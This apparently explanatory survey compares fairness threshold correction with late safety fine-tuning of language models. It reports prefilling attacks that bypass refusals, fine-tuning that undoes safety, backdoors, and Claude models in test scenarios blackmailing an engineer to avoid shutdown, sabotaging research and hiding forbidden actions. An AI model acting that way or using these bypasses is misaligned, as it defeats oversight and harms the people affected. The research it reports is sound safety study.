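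A classifier trained only for accuracy will use group and ignore the feature. Its output is just the person's group, so a later correction can use only that. The only way to treat both groups equally is to ignore the output, which gives an error rate of 50%. A classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds could have used the feature instead, with an error rate of 10%.

The failure depends on what the classifier outputs. If it had reported probabilities based on both group and feature, members of group 1 would score about 0.99 or 0.68, depending on the feature, and members of group 0 would score about 0.32 or 0.01. A threshold of 0.7 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 0 would then accept exactly the people whose feature is 1, which is the fair classifier with a 10% error rate. Late correction works here because the scores still distinguish people by feature within each group.

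Woodworth and colleagues prove their result for the 0–1 loss and the hinge loss, two training objectives that reward right answers without requiring accurate probabilities. Squared error does encourage accurate probabilities, but they show that the correction can still fail if the model has to be very simple, for example if it can use only one feature. They conclude that developers need to consider fairness during training, although the second step of their own two-step method is a post-processing correction.

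### Testing 11,000 models

Only experiments can show how often real data resembles that example. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) looked for cases where an earlier measure beats threshold correction. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five from a US census survey and one from a survey of medical care. They used 20 algorithms, some ordinary and some combined with a pre-processing or in-processing method, and trained 50 versions of each with different settings in each of 11 test scenarios.

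Many earlier papers compared threshold correction with newer methods on unequal terms. They required threshold correction to remove the whole disparity, while the newer method could leave some. The methods also started from different underlying models, so one could look better at achieving fairness only because its model was more accurate. Cruz and Hardt dealt with the first problem by letting the true and false positive rates differ between groups by up to a chosen amount $r$. They dealt with the second through unprocessing, their term for reversing a fairness correction.

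1. Take each trained model, including those trained to be fair, and choose the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness.
2. Pick the model that is now the most accurate.
3. For each value of $r$, find the thresholds that make this one model as accurate as possible while keeping the disparity within $r$.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models in that scenario, using new data.

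At every level of disparity, this one model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the other models, within the margin of error. Once the model's scores were available, finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while two of the in-processing methods took 10 to 100 times as long as training an ordinary model.

The result favors late correction slightly less than it seems to. In three of the five main census tests, the most accurate model at step 2 had been trained with a pre-processing or in-processing method, so the best approach in those tests combined an early fairness method with a late correction. The early method helped by making the scores more accurate, though, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that this may be partly because some of these methods use much more computing power.

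Hardt also helped invent the method that won, but the code and detailed results are public, so others can check them. The study covers only tabular data, with columns such as age and education, and not images or text. Standard algorithms probably come close to the ideal score on tabular data. The medical survey was the smallest dataset and gave noisy results, and Cruz and Hardt say scores may be further from ideal on small datasets.

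### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Post-processing mostly performed well in later comparisons. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a second model that adjusts the predictions of a finished one. On three common datasets, it gave almost the same balance of fairness and accuracy as a well-known in-processing method. Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared all three kinds of method on artificial records generated to protect people's privacy. Training on such records can make models less fair. Post-processing gave the most stable results. In-processing kept accuracy high but reduced disparities less, while reweighing, a pre-processing method, reduced them reliably but often made the model less accurate.

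In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a widely used threshold tool to models in eight settings, including lending, health care and criminal justice, and measured the gap between groups' acceptance rates. The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points.

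All five failures on the large gaps became improvements after one of two changes: leaving out very small groups, or choosing the thresholds on data the model had not trained on. Models tend to be overconfident about their own training examples, so thresholds that balance the groups in the training data may not balance them among new applicants. Cruz and Hardt had chosen their thresholds on separate data. These failures seem to come from how people apply the method, but the tool allowed the mistake, and an organization could easily make it too.

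*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. It examines software that colleges buy to predict which students will drop out. A college usually can't see inside such a model or retrain it, so one of its few options is to change how it uses the output. The researchers built a stand-in model from 168,550 student records at a Canadian college and tested six post-processing methods on it. The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favored groups that were already ahead, because the researchers' versions treated small groups as disadvantaged and large ones as advantaged.

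McConvey and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Cruz and Hardt, who fixed one definition of fairness and asked which method achieves it with the least loss of accuracy. McConvey and colleagues judged each method by several definitions, which no method can fully satisfy at once when the groups succeed at different rates. Their study didn't test any preventive measures, so it can't show that they would have worked better. It does show that a college can improve its fairness score while struggling students in some groups still get no help.

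### Why the correction works here

Correcting thresholds is easier than most late corrections to language models. An organization can calculate the number it wants to correct from its records, whereas nobody can list all the prompts that might trigger a backdoor. The organization also makes the final decision itself, so an applicant can't get around the threshold by rewording a question, as a user might with a chatbot. The thresholds may stop working if the mix of applicants changes or a vendor updates the model, but the organization can detect this by measuring the rates again and can then easily choose new thresholds.

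Correcting a classifier's decisions doesn't require the model to forget anything. In Woodworth's example, the correction fails because the classifier has discarded useful information, so a model that retains more is easier to correct. Even when the correction works, it removes none of the original disparity from the scores. *FedFACT* (2025), which proposes both in-processing and post-processing methods, notes that post-processing can't remove bias from what a model has learned internally. Post-processing would therefore leave the bias in a language model's representations unchanged.

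Fairness training was not clearly harder to undo. Cruz and Hardt took models that two in-processing methods had made fairer and "unprocessed" them by changing their decision thresholds, which raised the disparities to about the same level as in ordinary models. This matters little if the organization controls the thresholds and wants to be fair, but it would matter a great deal if someone else controlled them and wanted the old results back.

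### What threshold correction can't fix

Equalizing one measure can make another worse. In the worked example, lowering group B's threshold reduced the qualified share of its accepted applicants from 86% to 70%, while group A's stayed at 89%. A lender might see that as unfair to group A, or as a reason to distrust everyone it accepts from group B. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) addresses sufficiency, which requires accepted applicants to be equally likely to be qualified in every group, and the same for rejected applicants. Post-processing doesn't generally preserve sufficiency, and with many groups it may be impossible to achieve exactly.

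The correction also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. The Canadian college counted students who transferred elsewhere as unsuccessful, along with those who failed. Any method that equalizes error rates will build in that choice. Hardt and colleagues show that even perfect records of scores, groups and outcomes can't reveal whether a score depends on race itself or on something like income that differs between races. They recommend investing in better data first and using their correction only when that is no longer possible.

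Small groups may have too few past cases to set a reliable threshold. The college's records included only 154 students in the "unknown gender" category, which combined non-binary students with those whose gender data was missing. McConvey and colleagues set aside a quarter of all records for choosing thresholds and similar settings, so a threshold for this group would be based on about 40 people.

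A limited number of places can also prevent a correction. Lowering group B's threshold in the example raises total acceptances from 160 to 205, which a college with 160 places couldn't offer. In *Operationalizing Fairness*, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested a method that weighs missed cases, false alarms and fairness but never exceeds a fixed capacity. The capacity limit alone decided the threshold in more than 80% of the settings they tried, however much weight they gave to fairness.

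The most serious obstacle may be legal, because the method treats two people with the same score differently depending on their group. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wanted to end "race norming", which meant converting test scores separately within each racial group. Singh and colleagues argue that group-specific thresholds are also unlawful in American lending, and their method uses one threshold for everyone.

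An organization may not know which groups its applicants belong to. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that a correction can instead use estimates of how likely a person is to belong to each group. This solves the problem of missing records, but it may not solve the legal problem, because the decision would still depend on a guess about the person's race or sex. Some pre-processing and in-processing methods use group labels in training but not to score new applicants. For an American employer, those methods may be easier to defend in court, even if threshold correction would give a better balance of fairness and accuracy.

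## Why late corrections leave traces

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike threshold correction, yet corrected language models have still produced facts they had been trained to forget and responded to old triggers. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations, and more than one may apply to the same model.

### Training stops when the answers are right

Training changes a model's weights to reduce error on the correction data. Once the model answers the prompts in that data well, little error remains and the weights hardly change, even if the model would still misbehave on other prompts.

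A toy model can illustrate this. It is an invented example and doesn't describe any real network. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability

$$p = \sigma(4 - g),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The 4 is a tendency to misbehave that the model learned earlier, and $g$ is the strength of a brake that acts only on prompts like the correction data.

| | Brake $g$ | Misbehavior on prompts like the correction data | Misbehavior on other prompts |
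|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| After correction | 8 | 2% | 98% |
| After something weakens the brake | 4 | 50% | 98% |

Training on good answers minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, whose slope with respect to $g$ is $-p$. Training therefore strengthens the brake more slowly as misbehavior becomes rarer, with the size of the slope falling from 0.98 at the start to 0.02 when $g$ reaches 8. A model that never learned the behavior might have a $-4$ in place of the 4 and no brake. It would also misbehave 2% of the time on the developer's test, but its good behavior would not depend on a brake that could be lost.

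This result assumes that training can change only the brake. If training could also lower the original tendency at the same rate, that tendency would fall from 4 to 0 while $g$ rose to 4, and misbehavior on other prompts would drop to 50%. How much of a trace remains in a real network therefore depends on which parts the correction changes.

Reinforcement learning can similarly run out of errors to correct. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this kind of training scores only answers the model itself writes. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes the beginning of a harmful answer, so training can almost never penalize what would have followed.

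In their work on making forbidden knowledge hard to learn, Li and colleagues put the general point in mathematical terms. Let $v$ be the gradient that new training data produces, meaning the direction and size of the change it calls for in the weights. Let $\Pi v$ be the part of $v$ that affects the forbidden ability. After one small training step with learning rate $\eta$, the ability rises by at most about

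$$\eta L \left\|\Pi v\right\|,$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the ability can change with the weights. Unlearning methods usually lower the ability itself and do nothing to limit $\Pi v$. The researchers construct two models that give identical outputs but would gain the ability at different speeds.

One experiment used a small Qwen model that had not been trained on anything about certain invented authors. Researchers applied several unlearning methods to suppress answers about these authors, then trained the model on other facts about them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the measure of how much of the answers the model could reproduce rose from 0.112 to 0.326 when the unlearning method was NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 when it was RMU. Blocking updates through the tenth of internal channels that seemed most involved reduced the gain by 24%, so those channels accounted for some of the gain but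 not most of it. The facts were new to the model, so the experiment shows only that the model could still learn after suppression.

Running out of errors explains how a trace can survive, but it doesn't explain why corrections sometimes change behavior well beyond the data they train on. Safety training without the trigger still removed the backdoor from the smallest sleeper agents, and training on a little secure code stopped GPT-4o from giving misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. In the toy model's terms, training in these cases must have lowered the tendency as well as raised the brake.

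### A thin layer over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for something like the brake inside small networks. They trained a network to count a given letter in strings, nearly always "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" in strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the network could succeed by counting "a" as before and adding one.

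In one experiment, a network seems to have kept its ability to count "a"s after gentle fine-tuning on a new task. When the researchers deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, it went back to counting "a"s and got worse at the new task. A probe could also still read the number of "a"s from the network's activations. The researchers argue that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper" and leaves the older ability underneath nearly intact.

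A second experiment was more like correcting bad behavior than the letter-counting one was. The researchers trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. They also trained a control model on stories without twists. Finally, they trained all the models to write twists and measured how fast each one learned.

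One corrected model and its control both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the corrected model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. This compares $n_c$ with $n_0$ directly and points to a latent trace. The percentages are all close to sixteenths, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. However, the training loss agrees with them, since the corrected models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

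The layer may be thin partly because the fine-tuning was gentle. Jain and colleagues used learning rates of a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining average, as is common. In a related network whose workings they could inspect directly, the higher rate changed which letters the network attended to, as long as the training data offered no shortcut. But more forceful training doesn't guarantee removal. Pirate training left a recoverable backdoor even when it adjusted all of a model's weights.

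Later work mostly fits the idea that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and colleagues and reports that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards for open-weight models within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The neurons that Yang and colleagues found opposing a forgotten answer also look like a wrapper. But Xiao and colleagues' defenses kept accuracy on hazardous biology close to chance after retraining, which suggests that a late correction, though often thin, can go deeper when its designers aim for that.

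### Refusals in the first few words

Researchers have traced much of safety training's effect on refusals to the first few words of an answer. In Qi and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with safety training, began its answers to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers suspected that these openings prevented most harmful answers, so they tried one on the base version of the model, which had no safety training. On its own, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because the model had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal.

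Safety training can therefore succeed by changing only the opening. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. The probability of the answer is

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training drives the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor hasn't changed. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of safety-trained and base models at each position in harmful answers and found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens.

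An attacker can bypass a model's refusal by writing the opening of its answer. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful continuation 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

Fine-tuning also changes the first few tokens of an answer most. The safety-trained model made its largest errors there on 100 harmful examples, so training on them changed those predictions first. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

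To test whether the opening was responsible, the researchers modified the fine-tuning to strongly limit changes to the first five tokens and only weakly limit changes to later ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning on different kinds of data. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 1.5% for Llama-2 and 1.8% for Gemma.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2: ordinary | Llama-2: opening protected | Gemma: ordinary | Gemma: opening protected |
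|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Protecting the opening preserved most of the refusals, and the models still learned the harmless tasks about as well, except that Llama-2 did somewhat worse at mathematics. A company could build this protection into a fine-tuning service for its customers. It wouldn't stop an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker chooses how to train.

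The table also shows that harmless data doesn't always undo refusals. It considerably weakened Llama-2's refusals in two of three cases but had almost no effect on Gemma's. Shallow training can't fully explain this difference, because Gemma also began nearly all its refusals with the same few words, and harmful examples undid its refusals as easily as Llama-2's.

Refusal training doesn't have to be this shallow. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 unnatural examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal, along with harmless instructions to preserve its other behavior. When its answer was started with 40 harmful tokens, the new model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original, and it was only slightly less helpful on ordinary requests. This second late correction repaired much of what the first had missed. The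 model's refusals also held up better after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break them.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides safety training into stages to achieve a deeper effect. In three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO, and the difference persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens. The staged models were also more resistant to attacks that supply the start of an answer.

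Models may also recognize harm long after an answer begins. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and probing the activations there. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly the activations at the marker distinguished it from a harmless one. Activations at the answer's ordinary words gave a much weaker signal. So the link between recognizing harm and stopping is probably the shallow part, which may be why a few hundred examples could extend it.

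### The weight of earlier training

A correction may also fail to last because the training that came before it was so much larger. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, base this argument on data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving short codes to probable text and long codes to improbable text. The expected length of the code for a text of $m$ tokens is

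$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} -\log_2 p_\theta(x_k \mid x_1, \dots, x_{k-1}),$$

which is the same quantity that language models are trained to minimize. Ji and colleagues therefore treat training as a search for one code, of limited size, that compresses several datasets at once. The best overall code favors the largest dataset, since that is where shorter codes save the most.

They then ask what happens when a little new data joins a huge pretraining set and a small alignment set. Under their assumptions, the model's predictions move away from each of the older datasets by an amount inversely proportional to its size:

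$$|D_i|\,\Delta_i \approx \text{constant},$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the shift away from it. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The smaller Olmo 3 model had about 130 times as much pretraining as later training, so the formula predicts that new data would shift it away from the later training on the order of 130 times as far.

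In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in the closest comparison the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The researchers interpreted this as resistance to leaving the pretrained state. But the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict, which would also produce a lower loss.

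A second experiment tested how quickly further training reverses a correction. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Performance fell quickly at first and then leveled off, which is consistent with the models returning to their pretrained state. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

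In the same experiment, models trained on more good examples started out better but fell faster and ended up worse. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, according to which a larger alignment dataset should make the correction stiffer, so that it shifts less. Ji and colleagues attribute the faster fall to the models' greater distance from the pretrained state, like a spring stretched further. That is plausible, but it isn't the mechanism they derived.

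A more basic problem here is that the theorem ignores the order of training. It treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets together, so a small dataset's effect would be equally fragile whether it came first or last. If the theorem is right, late corrections are weak because they use little data. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that the result depends on an assumption about how probability is distributed in the data, and that cost kept them from testing it through a full course of pretraining and alignment.

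Later results suggest that the amount of data matters less than this account implies. Souly and colleagues could plant a backdoor with 250 documents whether the clean dataset was large or very large. In tests by Sam and colleagues, a model pretrained entirely on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding, although this account predicts that it would have safe behavior to fall back on. They hypothesize that safety training may integrate more deeply once a model has formed stable representations of language, which would make a moderately late start an advantage, but they leave this question to future work.

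A model's tendency to revert to its earlier training can also help developers, which may be why a few good examples were enough to repair GPT-4o. If so, the difficulty of a correction depends on whether it moves the model toward that training or away from it.

### Symptoms and causes

Developers who detect unwanted behavior can train the model on similar examples with better answers, which is the obvious remedy, but those examples may cover only one symptom of a wider problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this with Claude 4. In fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

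The team considered three possible causes. The safety training might have rewarded the misbehavior by mistake, training in other skills might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have had a gap that let the model fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was mainly responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools, whereas the model acted as an agent in the scenarios. Misbehavior was also more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the model were continuing a science fiction story about another AI. Further reinforcement learning improved the model's behavior, which counts against the first two causes.

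The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, with answers in which the model behaved well. This lowered the average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on cases like the blackmail test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of correction doesn't reduce misalignment much overall and makes it harder to detect, because the developer can no longer rely on the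 test that revealed it.

A dataset with no such scenarios worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehavior on the original test as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases had, and the model also did better on the broader audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

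Other changes addressed the suspected cause more directly. In one set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to the safety training also helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. This is what one would expect if the original training fell short because it lacked tools.

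This is good evidence that the content of a correction can matter more than its amount. It is weaker evidence that late correction works less well, since some of the broad training that worked was applied to a finished model. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully explain why their methods work and that their audits could miss other misbehavior.

Anthropic's staff differ somewhat in emphasis on how well such training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. The interpretability team now puts more effort into finding the root causes of unwanted behavior, partly because recent Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic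 reported new kinds of misbehavior by AI agents in simulated workplaces, including altering records and hiding a change to code. Because those tests were new, they don't show that the earlier corrections moved the problem elsewhere.

Training against a detector can also teach a model to conceal a behavior from that detector while keeping the behavior itself.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that correcting symptoms can be enough. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised corrections for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, aiming to improve several benchmarks at once without harming the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten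 problems. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to audits with longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

One likely reason for the difference is that these agents worked against several tests of each problem. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three benchmarks for privacy violations, for example. A change that improves all three is more likely to affect something they have in common than a change that improves only one. But benchmarks and audits measure only how a model behaves, so the corrected models could still hold traces of the problem that don't show in their behavior.

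### Unequal doses and selected cases

Late correction may look weaker than it is partly because it usually involves much less training than prevention, as in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. When the amounts of training are closer to equal, intervening earlier doesn't always work better. Glarou and Jaggi's models took longer to relearn what had been suppressed when suppression started later, and good examples helped GPT-4o more when they came after the insecure code than when they were mixed with it.

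Dose can't explain everything, however. The story-writing model relearned twists faster than a model that had never written them. A longer correction might have erased that difference, but some effect of the earlier training remained when the correction ended.

The published cases are also a biased sample. Researchers have little to write about when a correction works, but a surprising failure can become a well-known paper. Researchers who build models to study persistence also have reason to keep the ones that resist correction. For example, the failed attempts to build lasting backdoors are much less familiar than the sleeper agents.

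The ten problems that Chen and colleagues gave to their automated researchers may be biased in the opposite direction. They chose problems that already had public benchmarks, and such problems are probably among the easiest to correct because developers know what to look for. Neither kind of sample shows how often late correction fails in general. To estimate that, researchers would need to list unwanted behaviors before anyone had tried to correct them, then report every attempt, including routine successes.
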